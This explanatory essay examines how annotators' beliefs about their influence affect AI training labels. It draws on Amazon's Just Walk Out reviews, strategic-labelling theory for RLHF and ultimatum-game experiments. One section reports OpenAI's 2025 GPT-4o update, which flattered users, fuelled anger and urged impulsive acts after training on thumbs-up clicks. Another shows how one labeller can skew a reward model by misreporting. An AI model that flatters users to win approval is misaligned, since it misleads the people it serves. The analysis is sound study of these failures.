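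Amazon disputed this account. According to Entrepreneur, its spokesman Nathan Strauss said that employees checked only "a small minority" of visits, when the technology could not determine what a shopper had taken. He said their main job was to annotate video to improve the model. In a later, longer reply, covered in Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports that its Just Walk Out technology*, Amazon (2024) said that its associates label both real and AI-generated shopping data, and denied that they watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts.

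Both sides agree that people labelled training data and settled some individual purchases, but they disagree about how many purchases people settled. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since a denial about live video does not rule out checking a recording an hour later, and one sale could need several reviews. The system may also have improved between mid-2022 and April 2024. Amazon gave no review rate of its own, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

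Suppose a reviewer removes a yoghurt from a customer's list of purchases after watching the customer put it back on the shelf. If the receipt is still pending, her correction prevents the customer from being charged for the yoghurt. If the clip is for training, customers won't benefit until Amazon retrains the model, and perhaps not even then. One correction could also serve both purposes. The Information's account suggests that Amazon improved the system more slowly than it had expected, even with more than 1,000 people working on it.

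### Users' clicks and the flattering ChatGPT

OpenAI used clicks on ChatGPT's thumbs-up button as an extra reward signal in the 2025 update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Clicking the button takes far less thought than rating search results with a manual of more than 170 pages. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation.

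OpenAI trains on several reward signals, and their weights affect which answers score highest. In an invented example, an honest reply to a bad business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the signal from clicks, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks get 20% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66, but if they get 40%, the flattering reply does, by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI believes that its changes, taken together, had a similar effect by weakening the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

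OpenAI also used clicks to decide whether to release the update. It gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the model. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update on the strength of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. If people tend to reward agreeable answers, they will probably do so in a release test as well as in the training data, so the test is unlikely to catch the problem.

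The people who clicked could not have known most of this. They may have guessed that OpenAI kept their feedback, but the company explained the additional reward signal only after it withdrew the update, and it admitted that its release notes had said too little about what was different. The update also changed how memory and fresher data were used, but OpenAI thinks the clicks probably amplified the shift.

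The company then said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and committed to blocking launches over problems that testers notice, even if users' clicks look good.

### What companies do not publish

Few companies publish the share of labels they use, though Airbnb has published its filter rates. Google gives the number of raters and tests, but not the proportion of ratings that reach a training set. OpenAI did not say how many clicks it trained on or how heavily it weighted them. Companies often write their explanations of how they use labels in reply to critics, which affects what they emphasise. Google has good reason to tell website owners that raters can't change their pages' rankings, and Amazon was selling Just Walk Out to other retailers as automation.

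Even a published share would not show how much the labels mattered. The antitrust case produced a rare attempt to measure this kind of effect by retraining, though for data on users' behaviour. Google's lawyers asked the company's expert witness, Edward Fox, to test how far search quality depends on the volume of user data. Google retrained six parts of its search engine with less user data. The quality score differed by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117, while the gap between Google and Bing was 3.924. Nayak testified that removing all of Wikipedia from the search engine would lower the score by about half a point.

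The extra user data made almost no detectable difference on this test. Oard objected that Google had left many components out, that the score misses part of what users value, and that a frozen copy of the search engine cannot show the benefit of fresh clicks. The court held that user data is a critical input that directly improves search quality. Since expert witnesses with access to Google's own test results disagreed about the effect of so much feedback, a rater probably can't work out what effect her own labels have.

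| Destination | What the worker sees | What happens to the judgement | Time before any model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a system | A rating scale or two sets of results | The developer combines it with others to decide on a launch | No training follows; users get a different version only if the change launches |
| Checking other workers | An ordinary task | It becomes the known answer to a gold question | No direct change |
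| Fixing one case | A wrong reply or an unclear purchase | The company corrects it for that customer | The customer waits minutes or hours; the model changes only if the company also trains on the correction |
| Outvoted or filtered out | An ordinary task | The developer drops it | Never |
| Storage | An ordinary task | It stays in a log | Never, unless the developer uses it later |
| Automatic rater | An ordinary grading task | A second model learns to imitate it | The rater changes when trained; the original model changes only if the developer acts on the rater's scores |
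| Reward signal from users | A thumbs-up button | The developer rewards answers that people tend to like | At a later update; OpenAI released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year |

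## Why a belief about influence can change a label

When an annotator can't find out what happens to her labels, her guess about their influence can affect how long she spends on each one, what she clicks, and sometimes how she interprets the question. The theory on this comes from economics, computer science and philosophy, and it relies mostly on equations and invented cases rather than on work with paid annotators.

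### Whether checking is worth the time

Suppose the refund reviewer isn't sure of the shop's time limit. She can open the policy page or trust her memory. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013) treats a worker's accuracy as a choice of this kind, since good judgement takes effort that the employer can't observe. Checking pays for her if:

(pay at risk + perceived influence × stakes) × gain in accuracy > cost of checking

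Pay at risk is the pay the annotator expects to lose if her label is wrong. The stakes are how much money a correct chatbot is worth to her. Perceived influence ranges from 0, if she thinks nobody will use the label, to 1, if she thinks it will determine what the chatbot tells customers.

Suppose opening the page takes her 24 seconds, worth 10 cents at $15 an hour, and raises her chance of being right from 70% to 95%. One label in 50 is a gold question, and failing it would cost her a $10 bonus, so a wrong label costs her 20 cents on average. She would pay a dollar for the chatbot to get the limit right.

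| What she believes about her label | Expected benefit of checking | Does she check for 10 cents? |
|---|---|---|
| It counts fully | (20 + 100) × 0.25 = 30 cents | Yes |
| It counts 1% | (20 + 1) × 0.25 = 5.25 cents | No |
| The shop will throw it away | (20 + 0) × 0.25 = 5 cents | No |

She breaks even on checking at a perceived influence of 20%. Below that, it hardly matters whether she thinks her label counts a little or not at all. With higher stakes the threshold is lower, so if a wrong answer could injure a patient, and preventing that was worth $100 to her, she would check even at 1%. If stricter monitoring puts more than 40 cents at risk, she checks regardless of what she thinks will happen to the label. An experiment on closely monitored workers could therefore find no effect of perceived influence even if they cared about the outcome.

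Raters can also have a stake in the model working badly. For example, a rater at GlobalLogic who fears that her grades will train an AI to replace her may have less reason to be careful the more influence she thinks she has.

Formal models of annotation often leave out the influence term. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues define an annotator's utility as the value of her pay minus the burden of her effort, and only the company gains from a better model. They propose paying annotators according to checks on their work, because a model's performance depends on many people's labels and is a late, noisy measure of any one person's effort. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also calls the link between annotation quality and model performance unclear. Leaving out the influence term seems reasonable for someone on piece rates who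 will never see the product, but it is an assumption about people's motives that the formal model doesn't test.

Liu and colleagues treat a careless comparison as a coin flip. These random errors don't favour either reply, but they pull the vote towards an even split. If careful reviewers would prefer the 30-day reply by 70 to 30, and half of them stop reading and choose at random, the expected vote is 60 to 40. The estimated score gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41. With β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the 30-day reply by about 58 instead of about 4,800. Collecting more votes from the same reviewers would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

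### When a rater has a reason to exaggerate

A rater who has read a reply closely may still report a rating other than the one she believes is right. Suppose three raters believe that a reply deserves 4, 5 and 6. If the third rater believes that the shop averages the ratings, she can report 9 to move the average from 5 to 6, the rating she believes is right. If the shop takes the median (the middle rating), the result is 5 whether she reports 6 or 9.

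A median takes away her reason to exaggerate, but only if she knows the shop uses one. If she wrongly expects an average, she will still report 9. The median won't change, but the false 9 stays in the data, and the shop may later train a reward model on the individual ratings.

On a scale from 1 to 10, three raters who all reason this way about an average might report 1, 4 and 10. The average is still 5, and no rater can move it closer to the average they want by changing their own report. But every rating is false, and anyone reading the data would conclude that the raters disagree strongly about the reply, when their actual opinions were at most two points apart.

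Adding more raters makes exaggeration less effective but no harder. Among 100 raters, changing a 6 to a 10 moves the average by only 0.04, but it takes no extra time. A rater who believes her label counts slightly could therefore have enough reason to exaggerate but not enough to check the policy. Some people dislike misreporting even when it takes no extra effort, and gold questions can lead to penalties for it, so the influence raters think they have probably has to exceed some minimum before they exaggerate.

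Also, a rater has reason to exaggerate only if she expects others to disagree with her. If she thinks the reply deserves a 6 and expects everyone else to give it a 6, she can report 6 and get the result she wants.

### How one labeller can steer a model

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to models trained on comparisons. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeller can get a model she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other labellers do. They found that two existing methods for combining the preferences of people who disagree are not strategyproof.

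Their simplest example has two labellers and can be set at the refund desk. One reviewer cares only about firmness and the other only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.5 on both, while reply B scores 0.75 on firmness and 0 on warmth. A method that maximises the reviewers' total satisfaction picks A, by 1 to 0.75, which leaves the first reviewer with 0.5. Suppose she instead labels as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes firmness. A now appears to be worth 0 to her, so the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, and the method picks B. She gets 0.75 by pretending to dislike what her colleague wants, without overstating her own wish for firmness.

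The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, using a construction like the following. Suppose ten reviewers care only about correct time limits and an eleventh cares only about warmth. Reply A scores 0.99 on correctness. Reply B scores 0.01 on warmth and 1 on emoji, which nobody cares about. If everyone labels honestly, A is worth 9.9 in total and B is worth 0.01. But if the eleventh reviewer labels as if emoji mattered ten times as much to her as correctness does to any one colleague, B appears to be worth 10 and wins. She gains 0.01, and the total value falls from 9.9 to 0.01.

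The proof relies on a worst case in which the labeller knows which feature to fake, a reply with that feature and almost nothing else is available, and the method accepts a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. It shows that these methods offer no guarantee against one dishonest labeller, but it doesn't estimate how much damage a typical one could do.

An annotator who only picks the better of two replies can still express a preference ten times as strong as a colleague's, because the Bradley–Terry model infers strength from consistency. A person with a weak preference for emoji would choose the reply with more of them perhaps 60% of the time, and a person with a strong one almost always. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) that when labels vary with preference strength in this way,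 a labeller always does better by acting as if her preferences were stronger than they are.

More reassuringly, they also prove that ordinary pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof if every labeller always picks the reply she prefers, because she then has no strength of preference left to exaggerate. A reviewer who follows the instruction to choose the better reply presumably does this. But the result applies to a chatbot that reproduces the vote shares, as if it answered each question by following a randomly chosen labeller. Training with a weak penalty can instead make a reply that won 70% of the votes account for nearly 100% of the answers. The result also requires that a label's weight not depend on its content. Meta discarded close calls, so a Llama 3 annotator who knew this had a reason to report a slight preference as a clear one.

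### Hidden context and the Borda count

Even simple choices between replies can give annotators a reason to misreport. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an annotator's identity or the instructions she received. They prove that when a developer fits Bradley–Terry scores to randomly chosen pairs under these conditions, the scores rank replies by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others.

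Suppose five reviewers compare three refund replies. A is brief, B is friendly, and both give the correct 30-day limit, while C wrongly offers 60 days. Three reviewers rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. A wins 60% of the votes against B and 100% against C, an average of 80%, while B averages 70%. If the two who prefer B also mark C as better than A, A's average falls to 60% and B ranks first, but the training data then include two votes for a reply with a time limit that all five reviewers know is wrong.

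Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive from voting theory and don't test whether annotators act on it. Their main example shows why an annotator might want to act on it. A college-advice chatbot learns from students' votes on whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students are well off and find the information slightly annoying, a loss of 1 each, while the other 20% gain 10 each. Mentioning the grant gives an average gain of 1.2 per student, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. A student who needs the grant can't show in one honest vote how much it matters to her.

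An annotator's belief about their influence is hidden context, because the reward model never sees it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tried this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% when the researchers combined the halves without marking which comparisons came from which.

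A developer can use this method to detect that something unrecorded is affecting the labels, but not to tell whether the cause is people's values, their instructions or their beliefs about training. The method also relies on disagreement, so it could miss a mistaken belief that every annotator shared.

### What it costs to remove the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method can achieve only 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, where k is the number of labellers. They rely on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which applies to voting rules that involve no chance and can select any of three or more options. If voters can never gain by voting falsely under such a rule, it must always select the same voter's preferred option.

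Suppose there are ten reviewers and the rule follows the first. Her favourite reply is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others. The other nine share a different favourite, which is worth 1 to each of them and nearly 1 to her. The rule picks her favourite, with a total value of about 1, even though the other reply has a total value of nearly 10.

Rules that use chance are a little more flexible. Wojtowicz and colleagues examine one that answers each question as a randomly chosen labeller would want. In theory, it can also do arbitrarily badly, but the loss was limited when they calculated it from real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas and chatbot answers (the last from 2,387 annotators). Under this rule, honest labelling is the best policy even for a labeller who doesn't know her chance of being picked, as long as her answers can't change that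 chance.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method is closer to taking the median of three ratings. It uses each labeller's comparisons to estimate, with a margin of error, how much she values each feature of an answer, then takes the median across labellers for each feature. It chooses the behaviour that does best when the values within those margins are least favourable to it. A labeller who pretends to care a great deal about emoji changes her own estimate a lot but usually doesn't change the median.

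The method is only approximately strategyproof because the estimates contain errors. The limit on what a labeller can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons she makes, so quadrupling n halves the limit. The resulting model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow.

The 1/k limit doesn't apply to these guarantees because they assume that the model can adjust each feature independently. At the refund desk, the model could then make a reply firmer without making it less warm. The firm reviewer's trick worked because she could get firmer replies only by accepting less warm ones, which the assumption rules out. The developer must also keep each person's labels separate and collect many from each, which would be hard with thousands of contractors who come and go.

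### Reporting and teaching

An annotator may also adjust her labels to help the developer. The reviewer thinks the 60-day reply deserves a 2 but gives it a 1 because she wants the chatbot to learn that time limits matter. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan distinguish a literal person, who simply acts on her goals, from a pedagogic one, who acts so that a learner will understand those goals.

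In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed, as walking on the pavement always is. If the grass is allowed, a literal person, who is just walking to the destination, is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. If it treats her as literal, it should conclude that there is a two-thirds chance that the grass is forbidden. If it treats her as pedagogic, it should be certain that the grass is forbidden, because she would otherwise have walked on it. But if she was literal and the grass was allowed, the robot that treated her as pedagogic would be certain of something false.

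Corrections raise the same problem. When the reviewer changes "60 days" to "30 days" and leaves the rest of the reply alone, fine-tuning on the edited reply treats the unchanged text as approved. She may have approved of it, or she may have fixed only the one mistake that would cause trouble.

Milli and Dragan prove that, when the person and the robot share a goal, wrongly treating a literal person as a teacher never turns out better than wrongly treating a teacher as literal. The proof assumes that a teacher does at least as well with a literal learner as someone who isn't teaching. That assumption seems fair when a person shows a robot where to walk, but it's less safe when a reviewer gives a reply a 1 to teach the chatbot about time limits, because she can't see whether the chatbot will also learn to avoid the reply's friendly tone.

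They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people recruited online moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. The experimenters told one group that another person would learn from their route and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus. People in this group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which earned them nothing directly but gave the learner more information. People behaved differently when they knew someone would learn from them, but the learner was a person and the reward was immediate, neither of which is true for most annotators.

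A robot that took people literally inferred the safe colours slightly more accurately than one that expected teaching, even from people who were trying to teach, but the difference was not statistically significant. This may be partly because the teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the teaching group. A developer who corrects for teaching could therefore misread the large minority who just answer the question.

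### Whose judgement the label records

The reviewer's honest answer can depend on what she thinks her job is, although the discussion so far has assumed that she has one sincere opinion, which she might report, exaggerate or adapt for teaching. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles an annotator might have. She may extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to consider, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have her own authority to decide how the system should behave.

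Suppose a customer asks for a refund on day 31 because she was in hospital, and the chatbot politely refuses. The reviewer has to rate the reply from 1 to 5, and she could honestly and carefully arrive at different ratings depending on what the rating is for. If her job is to apply the owner's judgement, she should give it a 5, because the owner is strict about the limit and would do the same. If the shop wants evidence of customers' views, she should give it a 2, because she thinks a typical customer would find the reply harsh and rate it that way. If she is there to help decide what the chatbot should do, she might weigh sympathy against fairness to other customers and give it a 3.

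The paper questions whether a single annotator has authority merely because a company hired her. That authority would instead belong, with the developer's consent, to a group that represents the wider population.

Whether an annotator's beliefs about influence should affect her rating also depends on her role. If she is predicting the owner's view, it would be a mistake to change her rating because of its effect on the chatbot. If she is helping to decide how the chatbot should behave, she can hardly avoid considering that effect. Someone who finds that annotators rate differently when they expect to influence a model therefore needs to know which role the annotators had before calling the change an error.

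Instructions often don't say whose standards annotators should apply. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and the paper points out that they could have judged this by company policy, community standards or their own values. It suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree, and it proposes splitting the work by type of question. Designers could set the chatbot's style, people with relevant knowledge could judge its facts, and a representative group could decide how it handles political controversies.

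### Do annotators know the rule, and do they care?

The theory of strategic labelling assumes that people understand how a developer combines their labels. This is probably rare, since developers themselves may not know. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that common training methods implement particular voting rules, most notably the Borda count, even when their designers mean to stay neutral. To label strategically, an annotator would also have to know which labels the developer filters out and how other annotators are likely to label.

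An annotator who doesn't know how ratings are combined will find it hard to manipulate the result, but she may still try. The rater who reported 9 to a shop that used the median was wrong about the rule, and her label was still false. A vague idea that extreme ratings count for more would be enough to make a rater exaggerate. For the same reason, a developer who adopts a strategyproof method without telling annotators should not expect their labels to become more honest.

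Annotators' motives must vary too. A contractor who knows the developer only as "the client" has little reason to care what a chatbot says about headphones, so pay and checks on her work may explain most of her effort. The refund reviewer has more at stake, because she will have to deal with the customers the chatbot misleads. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider more contentious cases, such as labellers who misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives they favour. People are most likely to care about the result, and to expect others to disagree, when the question concerns values.

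However, people may have no settled opinion on those questions to misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without holding a real view, or form one on the spot from cues in the task, especially when judging values. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that annotators' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

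If people form judgements this way, their beliefs about training could be one of the cues. A reviewer with no firm view on the hospital refund might sincerely rate the refusal a 3 when she pictures one customer and a 2 when she pictures every customer the chatbot will turn down.

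## Experiments that tell people their choices will train an AI

Most of the direct evidence on whether people choose differently when they think an AI will learn from them comes from one team at Washington University in St. Louis, Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool. They told some participants that their choices would train an AI, told others nothing about training, and compared the two groups. The participants played a bargaining game for small sums rather than labelling chatbot answers, so any conclusions about annotators are inferences.

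### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, two people divide a sum of money, here $10. The proposer suggests a split, and both get the amounts suggested if the responder accepts. If she rejects the offer, neither gets anything, so turning down $2 costs her $2 and the proposer $8.

A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but earlier studies cited in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) found that people tended to reject offers below about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that low offers make people angry enough to pay to punish the proposer.

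The ultimatum game is useful for studying training because responders give up money when they reject an offer. A responder who turns down $2 to teach an AI to make better offers shows that she wants the change enough to forgo the $2. A user gives up nothing by clicking thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply, so the click is weak evidence of how much she wants the chatbot to change.

### Training an AI for oneself

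For their first experiment, Treiman and colleagues recruited 217 people through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. They dropped four who had reloaded the page and seen both versions of the experiment, which left 110 people in the training group and 103 in the control group. They told both groups about a follow-up session in the next few weeks, but told only the training group that their responses would train an AI they would face in that session.

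Each participant played 24 rounds as the responder, 12 with an AI partner and 12 with another participant. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 in random order, so they didn't improve in response to rejections, and participants couldn't watch an AI learn. In the training group, every round began with a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The picture stayed in a corner of the screen while the offer was showing. The control group saw neither the picture nor the words.

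Participants were playing for much less than $10. At the end, the experimenters picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was picked and nothing otherwise. A participant who rejected every offer of $3 or less would have lost about 5 cents on average. The follow-up session paid 15%, so an extra dollar from the AI would be worth three times as much in that session.

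The training group accepted fewer unfair offers (defined in the paper as $1 to $3) than the control group, and about as many fair ones. The reported statistics imply a modest difference in unfair offers accepted, roughly 0.36 standard deviations. If acceptance rates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the training group would accept fewer unfair offers than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 60% of the time.

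Kool explained this result to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, by saying that people realise it is worth giving up a little money now to get better offers next time. If that were the only reason, the effect should disappear when the trainers have nothing to gain.

### Training an AI for other people

In the second experiment, the experimenters told a new group of 107 people that the AI they were training would face other participants instead of them. Another 127 people trained an AI that they would face themselves, as before, and 101 served as controls.

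In the table, a p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the instructions made no difference.

| Comparison | Unfair offers ($1 to $3) | Fair offers ($4 to $6) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: trainers and controls | Trainers accepted fewer (t = 2.62, p = 0.01) | No detectable difference (t = −0.55, p = 0.58) |
| Experiment 2: training for oneself and controls | Trainers accepted fewer (t = 4.67, p < 0.001) | Trainers accepted fewer (t = 3.55, p < 0.001) |
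| Experiment 2: training for others and controls | Trainers accepted fewer (t = 4.99, p < 0.001) | Trainers accepted fewer (t = 2.08, p = 0.04) |
| Experiment 2: training for oneself and for others | No detectable difference (t = −0.39, p = 0.69) | No detectable difference (t = 1.34, p = 0.18) |

People training an AI for strangers rejected unfair offers about as often as people training one for themselves, so hope of a better bonus can't be the main motive. The gap from the control group was larger than in the earlier experiment, at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. People training an AI for themselves had the same instructions in both experiments, so the change in their gap from 0.36 to about 0.6 gives some idea of how much the effect varies between samples.

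Trainers in the second experiment also accepted fewer fair offers, apparently because they rejected more offers of $4. Their acceptance of higher offers did not differ. These trainers seem to have raised the minimum offer they considered fair, which trainers in the first experiment had not done.

Treiman and colleagues considered whether the second result arose because people who train a fair AI for others expect others to do the same for them in return. TRIADS describes a further version in which the experimenters said that nobody in the study would ever face the AI, and the results were very similar. People would have little reason to pay to train such an AI out of kindness to later players or hope of a returned favour.

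### What the participants thought they were teaching

Treiman and colleagues never told participants how the AI would learn from their choices. They acknowledge that the experiment therefore depended on what participants imagined, and they list three possibilities: the AI could learn to maximise its own reward, minimise the participant's reward, or make fair offers.

The same rejection would have different effects on these learners. Suppose an AI proposer maximizes the money it keeps and has learned that people accept $2 offers 70% of the time and $4 offers 90% of the time. Offering $2 earns it $8 × 0.7 = $5.60 on average, and offering $4 earns it $6 × 0.9 = $5.40, so it offers $2. If its trainers reject a few more low offers and the acceptance rate for $2 falls to 60%, offering $2 earns it only $4.80, so it switches to $4, as the trainers wanted.

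If the AI were meant to leave people with as little as possible, it would learn to make the offers that people reject, because a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing. Rejecting those offers would therefore backfire. An AI that copied the participants would learn when to accept an offer but not what to offer.

Treiman and colleagues expect that people would adapt if they knew the training rule, for instance by rejecting low offers more often if told that the AI was trained to maximise its own reward. The opposite case, in which rejections make the AI's offers worse, seems a better test of whether people are reasoning about training. Someone who knows that rejections have this effect and is thinking about what the AI will learn should stop rejecting offers.

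*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* describes no learning algorithm and reports no trained model. It also omits the results of the follow-up session, which existed mainly to give people a reason to care about the AI. The experiments therefore measure the effect of perceived influence, not actual influence. This helps isolate the effect of the belief, since both groups saw the same range of offers under the same rules. But developers can't use the findings to estimate how much better or worse a model would become.

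### The webcam and the second session

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which people again changed their behaviour to teach an AI to be fair. The picture of a webcam on the training group's screens might have made people behave more virtuously just because they felt watched. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the team removed the picture in one experiment, and the trainers still gave up money to make the AI fairer.

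The picture therefore can't explain the whole effect, but this check doesn't rule out other explanations. Trainers without a webcam on the screen still knew that somebody would use their choices, while the control group received no comparable message. Trainers could also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In a stronger comparison, the control group would see the words "Offer recorded for research" in every round, so that both groups felt observed but only one expected to teach an AI.

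The 2024 experiments may well include the two from 2023. GovTech describes the same two designs in the same order, with the same on-screen wording, so counting seven separate experiments across the two papers could count two of them twice.

For the 2024 paper, Treiman and colleagues also invited participants to play again, this time telling them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Participants returned two or three days later, according to GovTech. The most surprising result is that those who had trained an AI in the first session went on playing as they had before. The researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become habitual.

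"Habitual" seems a strong word for something people had done for about five minutes. They may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices, or not believed the new instruction. Or the first session may have convinced them that $2 out of $10 was an insult, which would be a change of mind rather than a habit. These explanations have different implications for annotators, but under any of them, a training project could still affect annotators' labels after a company moved them to an evaluation-only one. The experiments didn't test this on labelling work.

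### Intuition or calculation

When people train an AI that makes offers, their motives are hard to tell apart, because a trainer who wants to be fair and one who wants better offers for herself both have reason to reject $2. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, separated these motives by having the AI respond to offers instead of making them. In three experiments, participants again responded to offers, but some were training an AI that would respond to offers in a follow-up session. Those offers would come from the participants themselves or from other people.

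Someone who will later make offers to the AI she trains would maximize her earnings by accepting every low offer. If she accepts $2, she gets that money now, and if the AI learns from her to accept $2, she can keep $8 when she later makes it an offer. If the AI instead refuses anything below $4, she can keep at most $6.

Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The result is good evidence that trainers aren't working out how to make the most money. It is weaker evidence that they rely on intuition, because that conclusion assumes that a person who thought carefully about unfair offers would accept them.

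Some earlier research supports that assumption. In the first study in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, 54.3% of people accepted an unfair offer, and those who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection (the tendency to question a first, tempting answer) were more likely to accept. A second study, in which 306 people each responded to 20 offers, found the same pattern. But two other scales, of rational and experiential thinking, did not significantly predict decisions in the first study. A correlation across people also doesn't show how any one of them decided. A responder might reject an unfair offer after careful thought because she concludes that nobody should build an AI that accepts such offers, especially if it might one day bargain for her.

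### A notice that most people don't read

In the early experiments, trainers saw a reminder in every round. Annotators are more likely to see this information once, in a contract or consent form. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) examined this situation in two further experiments with the same game.

The first experiment varied whether participants could choose to have their data used for training, and whether they could read about how the data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who did read it rejected unfair offers more often. The second experiment compared short and long versions of the notice. Participants spent a similar amount of time reading each version, and their behaviour changed in similar ways.

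People chose whether to read the notice about AI training. Those who read it may already have cared more about fairness or AI, and they might have rejected more low offers without it. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to read the notice and check that they understood it. The people who consented without reading are still informative, because they knew that training was happening and it seems to have made little difference to them. A line about possible training in an annotator's contract may therefore not affect her labels until something makes her think about it.

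Treiman and colleagues point out that if only some people read the notice, the data will mix the choices of two groups who behave systematically differently. The model can't distinguish the two groups unless the developer records who read the notice.

### From a few cents to annotation work

Under the bonus terms of the 2023 experiments, players gave up a few cents for fairness, though *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, WashU's account of the 2024 paper, describes them giving up "a few bucks." Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that the amount matters, since people in other studies accepted unfair offers more often when more money was at stake. They suggest looking for the point at which personal gain outweighs the wish to train a fair AI.

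Small stakes may be fairly realistic for annotation, though, because reviewers usually lose nothing by skewing a rating unless it falls on a gold question. An effect that disappears when people stand to lose $50 could still matter in annotation work.

Participants and annotators also have different tasks. The responder in an ultimatum game has her own money at stake in every choice and no manual to check for the right answer, while the refund reviewer uses the shop's policy to judge how a chatbot treated somebody else. The people may be more alike than the tasks, since both groups include people doing short online jobs for modest pay (the median in the 2023 experiments was about $10 an hour). A specialist earning $400 an hour may not react the same way as the participants.

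Treiman, Ho and Kool ran all the training experiments described so far, so a replication by an outside team would be valuable. The closest independent work is *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021), in which people's choices in a different game trained an algorithm. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studies a real case, in which images that contributors had shared on the site Unsplash became training data for commercial AI. Participants in a six-minute experiment can do little except accept or reject offers, but Peukert and colleagues point out that people can also respond to AI training by limiting access to their existing work, changing what they make, or making nothing new.

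Results differ on the related question of whether people treat an AI partner differently from a human one. The 2023 experiments found no detectable difference. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people facing an AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games tested, including the ultimatum game. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their participants may not have felt much towards a partner shown only as an anonymous outline. If so, the size of the training effect may also depend on how vividly people picture the AI.

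### Distortion or considered judgement

Treiman and colleagues mostly treat the change in behaviour as a bias in the data. Treiman gave GovTech the example of people who drive with special care because they are training a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car trained by these people might be more dangerous than one trained on how people actually drive. She is clearly right if the developer wants to know what people normally do. Collecting data from more trainers wouldn't correct the bias, because they all shift in the same direction.

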